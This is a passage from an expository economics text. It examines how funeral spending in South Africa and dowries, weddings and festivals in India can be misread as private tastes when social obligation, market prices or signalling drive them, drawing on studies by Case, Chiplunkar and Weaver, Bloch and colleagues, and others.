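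Household members paid 90% of the cost, counting any cash they received from a funeral policy. Other relatives paid 6%, and neighbours, churches and employers paid most of the rest. In 24% of cases the household borrowed money, about 1,400 rand on average. About half of the borrowers went to moneylenders, a quarter to neighbours and 14% to relatives outside the household. Only 4% of households sold assets, perhaps because selling them takes too long.

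Moneylenders in South Africa charged 30% a month or more. At that rate, an unpaid loan of 1,300 rand grows to about 6,300 rand in six months, more than the whole cost of the funeral.

### A standard based on what the neighbours can see

Case and colleagues came across the local standard while training their interviewers. The researchers played a bereaved carer and made up answers about what the family had spent. When an answer did not suit the dead person's status and the family's position, the trainees insisted on explaining why it was wrong. The trainees evidently agreed on the right amount, which varied by family.

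The model turns that idea into an equation. The community expects a funeral of size $F^*$, which depends on two things:

$$F^* = S + \gamma \hat{Y}$$

$S$ is the amount that the dead person's status calls for, which the researchers estimate from the person's sex and relationship to the head of the household. $\hat{Y}$ is what other people think the household's income is. $\gamma$ is the share of that income, between 0 and 1, that they think is proper to spend. The household's actual spending is $F^*$ plus a random error.

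Neighbours and distant relatives cannot see a household's income, so they guess it from things they can see, such as its possessions. The true income $Y$ differs from their guess by a hidden amount $u$, which is negative when the household is worse off than it looks:

$$Y = \hat{Y} + u$$

The household borrows if its true income will not pay for the funeral that others expect, that is, if $Y < F^*$. Substituting the two equations gives the condition for borrowing:

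$$u < S - (1-\gamma)\hat{Y}$$

If the dead person's status calls for a funeral costing one rand less, the household has one rand less to find, so it spends less and is less likely to borrow. If instead the household is visibly poorer by one rand, the neighbours lower the funeral they expect by only $\gamma$, which leaves the household with $1-\gamma$ less to spare. It then spends less but is more likely to borrow.

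In an invented example of the difference, $\gamma$ is one third, and the spending required for status is 2,500 rand for a man and 1,900 rand for a woman.

| | Income as others see it | Expected funeral | Hidden shortfall that forces a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man dies | 6,000 | 4,500 | More than 1,500 |
| A woman dies | 6,000 | 3,900 | More than 2,100 |
| A man dies in a visibly poorer household | 4,500 | 4,000 | More than 500 |

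The woman's funeral and the poorer household's funeral both cost less than the one in the top row. But before having to borrow, the woman's family can cover a much larger hidden shortfall than the poorer family can.

### What happened to spending and borrowing

The estimates from the real funerals all have the signs the model predicts. Where the table gives a range, it covers estimates with and without adjustment for the household's size, possessions and education.

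| Comparison | Difference in spending (rand) | Difference in the chance of borrowing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The dead person was a woman, not a man | −577 to −635 | −2.6 to −3.9 |
| The dead person was a sibling, in-law or other more distant relation of the head, not a parent, spouse or child | −785 to −1,026 | −3.7 to −3.8 |
| Each extra asset the household owned | +316 | −0.9 |
| Each extra year of schooling of its best-educated member | +325 | −0.5 |
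| The household had paid for medical treatment before the death | −475 | +2.6 |
| The person died of AIDS | −928 | +6.7 |

The results for assets and AIDS are clear, while the borrowing results for schooling and medical treatment are only borderline statistically significant. AIDS is the most interesting case because it could also have lowered the dead person's status in the community, which would have led families to spend and borrow less on the funeral. They borrowed more, so the cost of the illness seems to have mattered more than any loss of status.

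Meat accounts for almost all of the difference in spending between men's and women's funerals. The only other significant difference the researchers found was that families spent slightly more on burial clothes for men. So the gap of about 600 rand is mostly the price difference between a cow and a goat. An observer who read it as a measure of affection would conclude that families cared less about their mothers than about their fathers, when they may only have been following the custom about which animal to kill.

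Borrowers also spent about as much on funerals as everyone else. After adjusting for any funeral policy payout and the age of the person who died, their funerals cost an average of 42 rand less, give or take roughly 215 rand. The average loan was several times that margin. We would expect borrowers' funerals to cost more than other people's if they were being extravagant, and less if they were economising.

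Case and colleagues also compared how funeral spending rose with household wealth among borrowers and non-borrowers. Each extra asset went with about 247 rand more spending for non-borrowers and about 206 rand more for borrowers, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers subtracted the loans from borrowers' spending, the increase per asset fell to 80 rand. Borrowers' own money would not have paid for funerals that matched their apparent position, and the loans made up the difference.

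### How large a share others expected

The two sets of estimates also allow a calculation of $\gamma$. In the spending equation, a rand of status counts as 1 and a rand of perceived income as $\gamma$. In the borrowing equation they count as 1 and $-(1-\gamma)$, both multiplied by an unknown scale factor $c$ that converts rands into probabilities. Dividing each spending estimate by the matching borrowing estimate therefore gives

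$$\text{status: } \frac{1}{c} \qquad\qquad \text{household means: } -\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,c}$$

The ratios for the two measures of status (sex and relationship) average about 18,300. Those for the three measures of household means (assets, AIDS and a cash payout from a funeral policy) average about −22,900. Dividing one average by the other cancels the scale factor, so $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is about 1.26 and $\gamma$ is 0.56.

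The estimates behind that average vary widely. Using assets alone gives a $\gamma$ of 0.71, compared with 0.41 for the policy payout and 0.38 for AIDS. The model requires all three ratios to be equal. A statistical test did not reject this, but one ratio is about four times another, and a test that cannot detect a gap that large gives the model little support.

Case and colleagues then fitted both equations jointly, which is more precise, and got 0.34, with a plausible range of about 0.17 to 0.51. They could not reject the possibility that the two estimates measure the same number. The lower figure deserves more weight, and they use it to conclude that others expect a household to spend about a third of its income on a funeral, in addition to what the dead person's status calls for.

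The model makes more sense if "income" in that sentence means the money a household can get hold of within days of a death, rather than a year's income. In the model, households borrow only when the funeral costs more than their entire income, as though they had no other bills. A quarter of them borrowed, so if this were annual income, a quarter would have had less than roughly 4,300 rand a year. *Requiescat in Pace?* (Case and Menendez, 2011) reports that one state old-age pension paid 740 rand a month in 2004, or nearly 8,900 rand a year. If income instead means ready money, others would expect a household to spend about a third of it on the funeral, plus the amount for status.

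### The same funerals without the neighbours

A modeller who left the community out could fit these data just as well. Suppose he assumes that each household has its own ideal funeral, costing $F_0$, and that its reward falls with the square of the distance from that ideal:

$$r(F) = -k\,(F - F_0)^2$$

The number $k$ measures how much the household minds missing its ideal. If the household is Boltzmann-rational, the probability that it spends $F$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta k (F-F_0)^2}$, which is a bell curve centred on $F_0$ with variance $1/(2\beta k)$. In the joint estimate, Case and colleagues also assume a bell curve, centred on $F^*$. The modeller would therefore get the same estimates and interpret them as the household's tastes.

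He can also explain the borrowing with the same algebra, by replacing the income that neighbours perceive with the household's usual income. A family may want a funeral in keeping with that income, and after a few bad months it will borrow to hold one.

| What the researchers found | If the household's own wants explain it | If an obligation explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Families spend less on women | They want a grander funeral for a man | Others expect a cow for a man and a goat for a woman |
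| Households with more assets spend more | People want better funerals as they get richer | Others expect more from those who look richer |
| After an AIDS death, families spend less but borrow more | They have less money but still want a funeral close to their usual standard | Others lower the standard by less than the family has lost |
| Borrowers spend as much as others | They want the same funeral whatever it costs them | They are paying to meet the standard |

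The loans would lead the modeller to infer a very strong want. Borrowers could have avoided the average loan by spending about a third less on the funeral. Many instead borrowed at 30% a month, so the modeller would conclude that they valued the last rand spent on the funeral more than 1.30 rand a month later. The modeller could also blame impatience, since a household that values next month's rand at less than 77% of today's will accept such a loan even for something it only mildly wants. If an obligation drove the spending, the same loans show how much the household feared the social consequences of a cheap funeral.

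The readings do make different predictions for situations outside the data. Suppose a household's son in Johannesburg has been sending money home for years without the neighbours knowing. The household should spend more on a funeral than its possessions would suggest if its own wants determine the size, but not if the neighbours set it. Case and colleagues could not make this comparison because the study had no measure of income hidden from neighbours.

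They acknowledge in a footnote that they have no evidence that the pressure comes from the community or the wider family rather than from within the household. They favour the community explanation because ethnographers who have worked in the area think the community plays an important part.

The study also mentions that some South African communities have tried to agree on cheaper funerals, but relatives who travel from far away often would not accept them. This fits poorly with a purely private taste for expensive funerals, because a household free to follow its own wishes could spend less without an agreement with its neighbours, and relatives could not stop it. This is the study's best evidence of an obligation to spend, though it is brief and comes from qualitative reports, not from the data on the 3,751 deaths.

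The timing also supports the view that families spend out of obligation. Case and Menendez point out that the customs took shape when most people who died were small children, whose funerals were simple, or old people, who usually had insurance. AIDS then killed large numbers of uninsured adults in their twenties and thirties. The South African Council of Churches called repeatedly for affordable funerals, and the king of neighbouring Swaziland banned lavish ones, but Case and colleagues saw little change. A standard that depends on everyone else's behaviour would be slow to adjust in this way, but so would a sincere belief about what the dead deserve.

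### Funeral cover as evidence of what people want

Many people had paid for their funerals long before anyone could have pressured their families about the spending. For about 20 to 30 rand a month, a person could join a burial society or buy a policy that paid out only at death. Among the dead in KwaZulu-Natal who were old enough for a state pension, 79% had such cover, compared with 18% of those who died younger.

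A pensioner who insures her own funeral pays every month for something she will never see, and she will not have to face the neighbours if it goes badly. The obvious explanation is that she wants a good funeral, which is hard to reconcile with the view that funeral spending is only a response to pressure.

But she may be thinking of her children. If she expects the neighbours to hold them to a standard, insurance is the sensible way to spare them from borrowing from a moneylender. If the obligation is strong, many people would buy funeral cover even if they would gladly see the custom disappear. The cover is much better evidence against the idea that families spend on funerals because they cannot plan.

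At the time, women qualified for the pension at 60 and men at 65. The share of people with funeral cover was 35 percentage points higher among those just old enough for the pension than among those just too young. A sudden change in what people wanted cannot explain this gap. Those who qualified had begun to receive cash every month, at a pay point where funeral parlours and insurers were the only private firms allowed to do business. The economist Karla Hoff suggested to Case and Menendez that people who dislike planning may still buy what they know they will need if the seller is there when they have money. An observer who inferred wants from purchases would wrongly conclude that 59-year-old women cared far less about their funerals than 60-year-old women.

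Of the policies that Case and colleagues recorded, 91% paid cash, averaging about 4,500 rand, which the family did not have to spend on the funeral. Families who received cash spent about 1,750 rand more on the funeral than those who did not, less than 40% of the average payout. The rest must have replaced money that they would otherwise have borrowed or paid themselves, or been spent on something else.

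Funeral policies that paid no cash were not associated with higher spending, which suggests that people with cover did not simply have a stronger taste for grand funerals. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from fewer than a hundred policies, and some of those supplied a coffin or food that the recorded costs leave out.

#### Recent surveys

Funeral cover is still by far the most popular insurance in South Africa. In FinMark Trust's *FinScope Consumer South Africa 2025* (2025), a national survey with 5,600 interviews, 54% of adults had funeral cover, while only 19% had any other insurance. When asked which type of insurance was important, 58% named funeral cover. A death was the event that had hurt 38% most financially, about three times as many as named losing a job or a business.

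Older people remain the keenest buyers of funeral cover. In a retirement survey by the bank FNB, 78% of respondents over 60 had funeral cover and 38% had life insurance. FNB's *Life insurance versus funeral cover* (2025) attributes the popularity of funeral policies to the rising cost of burial and to a "deep cultural expectation" of a dignified send-off. Such an expectation is a form of obligation, but this is the bank's explanation of its customers' behaviour, not the customers' own.

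People also buy funeral policies for reasons other than the funeral. In 2026, allAfrica's *South Africa* reported that some people hold up to four policies at once to leave more money to their families. An insurance manager quoted there complains that customers treat funeral cover as a savings account. These customers' policies may mostly reflect a wish to leave an inheritance.

#### When the rules changed for everyone

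During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Africa temporarily limited funerals to 50 people and banned night vigils and the washing of the corpse. If families had held large funerals only because others expected them, the limits might have been a relief, since nobody could blame a family for obeying the law.

Few people in the available evidence describe relief. Sibisi (2023), in *An interpretive phenomenological analysis of the funerary ritual crises*, surveyed 101 people in the KwaZulu-Natal Midlands, most of them Zulu. About half were dissatisfied with how rituals were held under the strictest rules, and only 18% were satisfied. Just over half said the funeral restrictions had harmed them emotionally, mentally or spiritually. In the Eastern Cape, university researchers found that limits on seeing and touching the body were a major source of anxiety (TimesLIVE, 2020).

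These losses were of things that cost very little. Washing a grandmother's body or sitting with her overnight may matter a great deal to a family that would happily do without the tent and the cow. Of Sibisi's respondents, 53% thought that families could still bury people with dignity under the restrictions. None of the questions were about money, and two thirds of the respondents were in their twenties and had answered an online questionnaire, so many may never have had to pay for a funeral. Still, the answers make it hard to believe that obligation explains everything. A modeller who assigns a single reward to the whole funeral cannot represent a family that wants the vigil but resents the expense.

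### Agincourt: what happened to households afterwards

In 2004, Case and Menendez surveyed 473 households in Agincourt, a poor rural district in the north-east of South Africa, to learn how such funerals affected the families who paid for them. About 40% of the households were Mozambican. Funerals for people over five cost about 3,400 rand on average, or 40% of what an average household spent in a year on food, schooling and other shared goods.

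Households that had lost an adult in the previous five years spent about 20% less per person than households that had not. Each death of someone aged six or over was associated with a 4-percentage-point fall in school enrolment among members aged 5 to 25, 72% of whom were enrolled overall. Adults in these households reported more symptoms of depression and were 5.5 percentage points more likely to have had a month or more of worry in the past year.

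A death can cause all of these things by itself, since it brings grief and may remove a wage. Case and Menendez used two methods to separate the effect of the funeral from that of the death. One was to compare deaths at different ages. Funerals for children under six were cheap, at about 680 rand, and households that had lost a small child spent no less per person afterwards. Funerals for those aged 6 to 17 cost as much as an adult's, though few of these children are likely to have been earning, and spending per person fell about as much after their deaths as after an adult's. But the sample contained only about 14 deaths in this age group, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

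When they also accounted for how much the household had paid for the funeral, the number of deaths no longer predicted school enrolment, depression or worry, but the amount paid did. Each additional 1,000 rand was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in enrolment.

The funeral, rather than the loss, may have kept children out of school, but Case and Menendez had no data on these families from before the deaths, so they could not rule out that the children were already less likely to attend. They looked for signs that bereaved households had been poorer all along and found none in their possessions, education or housing. Families may also spend most on the people whose loss hurts them most, in which case the size of the funeral would predict depression without causing it. The researchers found little support for a version of this idea based on the dead person's status, but they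 had no measure of how close the family had been.

The evidence on what happens to a family's possessions is also somewhat mixed. Menendez told the Mail & Guardian that research in several parts of South Africa shows that households have fewer assets for many years after a death, particularly if they borrowed. In Agincourt, however, households that had lost someone aged six or over owned about as many assets as other households.

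Even if the funerals did cause the hardship, this would not show that parents valued a proper burial more than some of their children's schooling. If others imposed the standard, the children would be suffering from a penalty that their parents could not avoid.

Data from Agincourt also cast some doubt on the KwaZulu-Natal model. If personal status sets the standard, families should spend more on the head of the household than on other members. In Agincourt they did not, and above the age of five, neither age nor the person's importance as an earner affected the cost. Only the dead person's education showed any link to it, and that link was marginal. The sample had fewer than 200 funerals, compared with thousands in KwaZulu-Natal, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But Case and Menendez admit that they made very little progress in explaining why some funerals in Agincourt cost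 more than others.

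## Dowries, weddings and festivals in India: similar spending with different causes

When a daughter marries, an Indian family usually spends heavily on both a dowry (money and goods for the groom's family) and a celebration, which it holds mostly for its own neighbours and relatives. Families pay dowries because they are competing for grooms, and they seem to hold lavish weddings partly to show the neighbours how good a groom they have found. A household survey may record both as marriage spending, and a model with a single taste for weddings would wrongly attribute both to that taste.

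### Dowry as a price

Chiplunkar and Weaver (2023), in *Marriage Markets and the Rise of Dowry in India*, describe a simple market in which some grooms have good prospects, others do not, and the brides are all alike. Brides' families outbid one another until each is indifferent between paying for a groom and leaving its daughter single. Let $v_H$ be the value to her family of a groom with good prospects, $v_L$ the value of a groom without them, and $v_0$ the value of her staying single. The dowries are then

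$$D_H = v_H - v_0 \qquad\qquad D_L = v_L - v_0$$

If a share $q$ of the grooms have good prospects, the average dowry is

$$\bar{D} = (v_L - v_0) + q\,(v_H - v_L)$$

As an invented example, suppose that, compared with no marriage, a groom without prospects is worth 10,000 rupees to a bride's family and one with good prospects is worth 30,000. If families pay these amounts as dowry, the average dowry is 12,000 rupees when 10% of grooms have good prospects and 18,000 when 40% do. The average rises by half even though families' preferences haven't changed. A modeller who treated dowry as a taste for giving to in-laws would wrongly conclude that this taste had grown by half.

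No family can lower the price of a groom on its own, because if it offers 25,000 rupees for one who commands 30,000, another family will get him. But if every family offered 5,000 less, the same couples could marry and all the brides' parents would be better off.

Parents who pay a dowry when a daughter marries usually receive one when a son does. This makes sense if the dowry is a price, but it is hard to explain by a preference for generosity towards in-laws.

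Social obligation still affects dowries through $v_0$. *Wedding Celebrations as Conspicuous Consumption* (Bloch, Rao and Desai, 2002) reports that Indian parents regard getting a daughter married as their primary duty, and that an older unmarried daughter brings large social and economic costs. If the social cost rose by 5,000 rupees, $v_0$ would fall by 5,000 and every dowry would rise by the same amount. In KwaZulu-Natal, neighbours seem to have expected a funeral of a particular size. With a dowry, neighbours only need to penalise families who stay out of the marriage market, and other families' bids set the amount.

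### Why dowries rose

Chiplunkar and Weaver used a 1999 survey of rural households in 17 Indian states, which covered more than 74,000 marriages of household heads and their parents, siblings and children. The share of marriages with a dowry rose from about 38% in the 1920s to 88% by 1975, then stayed there. The median payment, in 2010 rupees, rose from about 4,300 in 1944 to about 18,100 in 1975. The median dowry was around twice a rural man's annual earnings in the 1960s and about 1.2 times those earnings in 1990.

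Some of these payments were decades old, so people may have misremembered them. Chiplunkar and Weaver checked this with another survey, which asked husbands and wives separately what their dowry had included. The couples gave matching answers 88% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Chiplunkar and Weaver then tested four explanations for the rise.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
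|---|---|---|
| Lower castes copied an upper-caste custom | Dowry begins among the upper castes and spreads downwards | All caste groups took it up at about the same time |
| Population growth produced more brides than grooms, since men marry later | Dowries rise where brides outnumber grooms | No clear link with dowry, but women married later |
| Lower-caste families bid for higher-caste grooms | Dowries in higher castes respond to changes in the schooling of lower-caste men | No clear link |
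| More grooms had schooling and better jobs | Better-educated grooms receive more | Each extra year of a groom's schooling went with about 1,000 rupees more |

The schooling estimate compares siblings who married within the same five years, so lasting differences between rich and poor families cannot explain it. Chiplunkar and Weaver multiplied the payment for each year of schooling by the growth in grooms' schooling, and the result accounted for more than two thirds of the rise in dowries.

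That calculation assumes that families pay for schooling itself. If they instead pay for a groom who is better educated than other men, more schooling for everyone should not change the average dowry. Chiplunkar and Weaver estimated the effects of a groom's years of schooling and his rank among comparable men at the same time. Each extra year of schooling was still associated with a dowry about 600 rupees higher, while rank had no clear effect. But the estimate for schooling was only borderline significant, and the one for rank was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The comparison of siblings is good evidence that better grooms command higher dowries, but the two-thirds figure is less secure.

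Chiplunkar and Weaver also considered whether dowry had spread as a norm, with social penalties for families that broke it. They rejected this explanation because it did not fit the pattern of payments within households. If they are right, campaigns to make dowry shameful may achieve little, since a family that agrees with the campaign still has to outbid families that do not.

After 1975 the largest dowries shrank in real terms. One likely reason is that educated grooms had become easier to find. When educated grooms are rare, a family that meets one will pay heavily because the next candidate may be much worse. As they become more common, the family can more easily walk away, so the extra payment for an educated groom falls. Chiplunkar and Weaver found this pattern in their data. A modeller who read the payments as tastes would conclude that Indian parents had come to care less about a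 son-in-law's education.

### A payment that the law forbids

India's *Dowry Prohibition Act, 1961* made it a crime to give or take a dowry. Since an amendment in 1986, the minimum sentence has been five years in prison, though a court can impose a shorter one for special reasons. The offender must also pay a fine of 15,000 rupees or the value of the dowry, whichever is more.

Parents who pay a dowry risk prison under India's Dowry Prohibition Act, but the Act also gives them some protection. Prosecutors cannot use a victim's own statement to charge that victim under the Act. People on trial for giving a dowry do not have to prove their innocence, although those on trial for taking or demanding one do. The law is therefore more sympathetic to these parents than a simple revealed-preference reading, which would conclude from the risk they take that they must want to pay very much.

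The Act also allows wedding presents that nobody demanded, as long as the family enters them in a list. Presents from the bride's side to the groom must also be customary and not excessive for the giver's means. A gold ring can therefore be a legal present or an illegal dowry depending on whether anybody asked for it, but a survey of spending would record it the same way in both cases.

The ban did not stop dowry payments. In a later round of the survey that Chiplunkar and Weaver used, families had paid a dowry in 95% of marriages between 1960 and 2008. More recent evidence is local. Guérin, Natal and colleagues (2024) surveyed households in central Tamil Nadu three times between 2010 and 2021 and found fewer marriages between cousins and more dowry in marriages outside the kin group.

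The Supreme Court is still dealing with weak enforcement of dowry law. In August 2026 it issued directions to speed up dowry trials, after reviewing how far officials had complied with its December 2025 judgment (Mohanty, 2026, *SC issues directions for speedy trials in dowry cases and social campaigns*). The directions also cover the officials responsible for preventing dowry (Mittal, 2026, *Dowry Prohibition*).

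### Parents who save because they have a daughter

Because dowry is illegal, no bank will openly lend money for one, so many parents start saving years ahead. *Household Savings and Marriage Payments* (Anukriti, Kwon and Prakash, 2018) measures how much of this saving the expected dowry causes.

Simply comparing parents of girls with parents of boys would be misleading. Some Indian parents abort female foetuses, and many keep having children until they have a son, so families with girls differ from families with boys in other ways. But the sex of the first child is close to random in India. Parents whose first child is a girl have more daughters on average, and so more dowry to pay.

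To estimate the dowry parents expected, the researchers assumed that parents look at recent weddings in their own caste and state. They averaged the dowries in that group for the year of the child's birth and the four years before it, using data on 17,401 marriages between 1986 and 2007. If dowry causes the saving, the gap between firstborn-girl and firstborn-boy families should be wider where dowries are higher.

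Anukriti and Prakash report in the World Bank's *How dowry influences household decisions in rural India* that, at the average expected dowry of 26,120 rupees, families with a firstborn girl saved 1,613 rupees more per person each year. The families put the money in banks and similar institutions, and did not buy more jewellery years in advance. Their measured consumption did not fall. The fathers worked more days a year, which paid for at least part of the saving.

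A modeller who did not know about the coming dowry would have to explain why these fathers work and save so much. Patience is the obvious candidate. Suppose that a household earns 100 now and 100 later, can save or borrow without interest, and has logarithmic utility. It will plan to consume later $\gamma$ times what it consumes now, where $\gamma$ is its discount factor. If it saves $s$ and expects to pay a dowry of $D$, then

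$$100 + s - D = \gamma\,(100 - s)$$

The modeller leaves out $D$ and solves for $\gamma$. In the table, all three households have a true discount factor of 0.9.

| What the household expects | What it does now | Discount factor that the modeller infers |
|---|---|---|
| To pay a dowry of 40 | Saves 16 | 1.38 |
| No dowry | Borrows 5 | 0.90 |
| To receive a dowry of 40 | Borrows 26 | 0.58 |

The two households are equally patient, but their future incomes differ because of the sex of their children. The modeller would mistake this for a difference in character and conclude that the girl's parents care more about the future than about the present, and that the boy's parents are reckless.

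The mistake would matter if someone used the estimate to predict other behaviour. They might expect parents who save this well for a dowry to invest just as carefully in preventive health care, which also costs money now and brings benefits later. But Anukriti and colleagues think dowry is unusually easy to save for, because parents know the going rate, have little doubt that they will have to pay it, and are reminded of it at every wedding they attend. Failing to save also has severe consequences, because a daughter without a sufficient dowry may not find a suitable husband in time.

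The effect appeared only in households above the poverty line. Anukriti and colleagues think very poor parents probably have nothing to spare. A modeller might instead infer that these parents are impatient or care less about their daughters.

There was also some evidence that sons in firstborn-girl families got less schooling as expected dowries rose, possibly because they had gone to work to help pay the dowry. In a model that left out dowries, these parents would seem not to value their sons' education.

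### Gold prices and the survival of girls

Saving for a daughter's marriage might look like devotion to her, but another study, using a different kind of record, found parents responding to the same future dowry in a way that looks like the opposite of devotion.

Gold is a large part of most dowries, and India imports more than 90% of its gold, so a rise in the world price makes a daughter's marriage more expensive for her parents. In *The Price of Gold*, Bhalotra, Chakravarty and Gulesci (2020) used this link to test whether the cost of dowry leads parents to neglect or abort girls. They matched monthly gold prices from 1972 to 2005 with more than 100,000 births.

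In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, they report that up to 1985, a one-standard-deviation increase in the monthly gold price raised the death rate of girls in their first month by 6.4%. Boys' deaths did not change significantly. After ultrasound scans became widely available in the mid-1980s, the response shifted to before birth, and an increase of the same size during pregnancy lowered the probability that the baby was a girl by 0.3%. Girls who survived were also slightly shorter as adults, which suggests that their parents had fed them less well.

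Parents can have good reason to react to this month's gold price even though the wedding is perhaps 18 years away. In an earlier draft of the study, Bhalotra, Chakravarty and Gulesci (2016) found that gold prices follow a random walk, so today's price is the best available forecast of any future price. They also found that families do not offset a higher price by giving less gold, so the value of dowries rises roughly in proportion to the price.

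The draft also examined a sudden jump in the price of gold, which in February 1980 was 179% higher than a year earlier. Among Hindus, the gap between girls' and boys' death rates in the first month of life widened by 4.3 percentage points for babies born just after the peak. It did not change significantly among Muslims, Christians and others, who have a weaker dowry tradition. This comparison helps to rule out other events of 1980 as the cause, such as the rise in oil prices, because they would have affected every family. The results held when the later analysis also adjusted for oil prices and rainfall.

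Anukriti and colleagues, by contrast, found that families with a firstborn girl had more sex-selective abortions even without dowry, and that higher expected dowries did not significantly increase the number. They also point out that parents who already have a son seem not to mind the sex of the next child, which would be strange if they were mainly avoiding dowries.

The two findings can be reconciled. The effect of gold prices on births after 1985 is small, and a study that relies on differences in dowry between castes and states could have missed it. The price of gold may have swayed some parents, while most of the preference for sons had other causes.

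A modeller who sees only the bank accounts of parents with daughters may infer that they love their daughters enough to work extra days for them. Another who sees only birth and death records may infer that these parents hardly value girls at all. Both have treated the response to an expected payment as a measure of affection. Affection does not move with the gold price from month to month, so it cannot explain the monthly changes in girls' deaths. Those changes show how parents react when a daughter becomes more expensive, not how they would treat daughters if marriage cost nothing. The findings of Anukriti and colleagues suggest that many would still prefer a son even then. The role of cost does not excuse the deaths, but it affects which measures might prevent them.

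### Weddings that introduce the groom

The wedding celebration costs less than the dowry. In the Karnataka survey that Bloch and colleagues used, the bride's family spent an average of about 2,950 rupees on the celebration, in 1994 prices. That is about a seventh of the average dowry of 21,000 rupees among families that paid one.

Bloch and colleagues began by interviewing 100 households in two villages. People said they paid dowries to get desirable grooms. They usually justified the size of the wedding celebration by what the community expected, which they judged from other recent weddings. But many families went well beyond the acceptable minimum.

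One father with two acres of land had held a wedding he could not afford. The guests included a local politician, and the couple left in a large white car. When the researchers asked why he had spent so much, he said his daughter had married into a "good family" and he wanted a "show". The groom had a degree and a clerical job in the city, and his father was a fairly wealthy landowner from another village.

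That last detail suggested that a large wedding is a form of signalling. A good match raises the standing of the bride's family, but only if the neighbours know about it. They already know a groom from their own village, but a groom from elsewhere may be known only to his new in-laws. A large wedding lets the neighbours see who he is.

Bloch and colleagues write the utility of the bride's family as

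$$U = u(Y_w - D - C) + \big[\pi + (1-\pi)\,p(C)\big]\,v(z_h)$$

$Y_w$ is the family's wealth, $D$ the dowry and $C$ the cost of the celebration, so the first term is the value of the money that remains. $z_h$ is the groom's wealth and other qualities, and $v(z_h)$ is the status he brings if the neighbours know about them. They already know with probability $\pi$. If they don't, they learn from the celebration with probability $p(C)$, which starts at zero and rises with spending at a decreasing rate.

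The family should keep spending until the last rupee costs as much as it brings in:

$$u'(Y_w - D - C) = (1-\pi)\,p'(C)\,v(z_h)$$

If the neighbours are sure to know the groom, $\pi$ is 1, the right-hand side is zero, and there is no reason to spend on display. Spending rises as they become less likely to know him, and it rises further for a better groom.

The following example uses invented numbers, with money in thousands of rupees. Each rupee is worth the same to the family however many it has left. An ordinary groom brings status worth $v=16$ and a good one brings status worth $v=36$. The neighbours already know a local groom with probability $\pi=0.75$ and never know an outsider ($\pi=0$). A celebration costing $C$ informs them with probability $C/(1+C)$, so the family does best by spending $\sqrt{(1-\pi)\,v}-1$.

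| | Ordinary groom | Good groom | Extra spent on the good groom |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same village | 1,000 rupees | 2,000 rupees | 1,000 rupees |
| From another village | 3,000 rupees | 5,000 rupees | 2,000 rupees |

All four families value status and money in the same way. A modeller who explained their spending by a single taste for weddings would conclude that some of them enjoy weddings up to five times as much as others. The modeller would also expect the family that spent 5,000 rupees to spend that much wherever the groom came from, but it would have spent only 2,000 on a wedding to an equally good local man.

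Even in this model, families face some pressure to put on a display. A family gets no status from a groom the neighbours know nothing about. Bloch and colleagues justify this by supposing that the neighbours assume the worst about him. A modest wedding for an unknown groom would therefore damage the family's reputation, and a family that cared nothing for show might still pay for a bigger one to avoid that.

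#### The test in Karnataka

Signalling can explain almost any visible spending unless the theory specifies who is signalling what to whom. This theory does, and marriage customs in Karnataka, a state in southern India, made its prediction testable. Some communities there forbid marriage within the village (village exogamy), while others allow or prefer it. A family inherits its community's custom rather than choosing it, so its own liking for big weddings should not affect which rule it follows.

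The survey covered 800 households in five districts. Many had no woman of the right age or gave incomplete answers about her marriage, which left about 370 marriages to analyse. Roughly two thirds came from communities that practise exogamy. The researchers measured the groom's quality by his land and schooling. For land, they could use only whether he owned any, because the interviewers had recorded amounts in inconsistent units.

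The result for land matches the model's prediction. Where brides could marry within the village, families spent about 1,100 rupees less on the wedding if the groom had land, though this difference was not statistically significant. Where brides had to marry outside the village, families spent about 1,400 rupees more if he had land. The two effects differ by about 2,520 rupees, nearly the average cost of a celebration. The result for schooling was in the same direction but was not significant by itself.

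A referee suggested that the bride's family might instead be compensating guests for their time. Guests from the groom's village might expect better entertainment if their time is valuable, and grooms with land or schooling might come from villages where it is. Bloch and colleagues added the average schooling in the groom's village to the analysis as a measure of what the guests gave up. It had no significant effect, and the contrast for land stayed at about 2,590 rupees. The check is useful but not decisive, because a landowner may bring more relatives to his son's wedding whatever the schooling in his village, and the bride's family would have to feed them all.

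The model did much worse at explaining dowries, and none of the versions that Bloch and colleagues tried accounted for more than 7% of the variation. Exogamy made no clear difference, which fits the view that dowry is not a display. But grooms with land received dowries about 11,000 rupees smaller, whereas the theory that dowry is a price predicts larger ones. The data may be too noisy. Some families in the sample had received money from the groom's side, and net payments varied so widely that 370 marriages were too few to show much about them. The far larger study by Chiplunkar and Weaver deserves more weight on dowries.

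In this sample, dowries were also about 800 rupees higher, and celebrations about 150 rupees cheaper, for each year later that a couple married. Villagers told the researchers that weddings had become less lavish because dowries cost so much. A single taste for weddings can't explain both trends, because it would have to grow and shrink at the same time.

Other figures in the study need care. Bloch and colleagues say the average dowry was six times a family's annual income, but their figures for wedding costs imply an income of around 15,000 rupees, which would make the dowry less than a year and a half's income. The sample is also small for the question, because the main result depends on marriages that combined a landed groom with a bride who was free to marry within her village. If landed grooms were equally common under both customs, there were only about 30 of these. The average marriage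 in the sample took place in 1980. Most rural brides still marry outside their village, but neighbours with phones may now learn about a groom without attending a feast. If the model is right, that should have made some weddings smaller.

### Festivals

A village festival, like a wedding, can involve food, visitors and new clothes, but families do not use it to introduce a son-in-law. *Poverty and Public Celebrations in Rural India*, Rao's study of South Indian villages, distinguishes spending to maintain networks of mutual obligation from spending to compete for status.

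A household that spends to keep up its network is buying something close to insurance. It takes part in the festival so that its neighbours will still regard it as one of them when a crop fails or someone falls ill. Its contribution shows that it fears being left without help, but it may not enjoy the festival. It would have less reason to take part if it had savings or a reliable insurer.

A household that competes for status has a different reason to spend, and that reason remains when it has more money. Rao links this kind of spending to social mobility and expects it to become more common as incomes rise. The household's status depends on how its spending compares with its neighbours', so a general rise in income can push everyone's spending up without changing anybody's position. Families in parts of rural China compete in the same way through gifts.

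The two reasons therefore lead to different predictions about a village that becomes richer. Spending on networks may fall as people need each other less, while spending on status rises. A survey might find the festival budget unchanged, and a modeller would report a stable taste for festivals, even though the households' main reason for spending had changed from mutual insurance to competition for status. The heavy festival spending in Udaipur could reflect either motive, or simple enjoyment.

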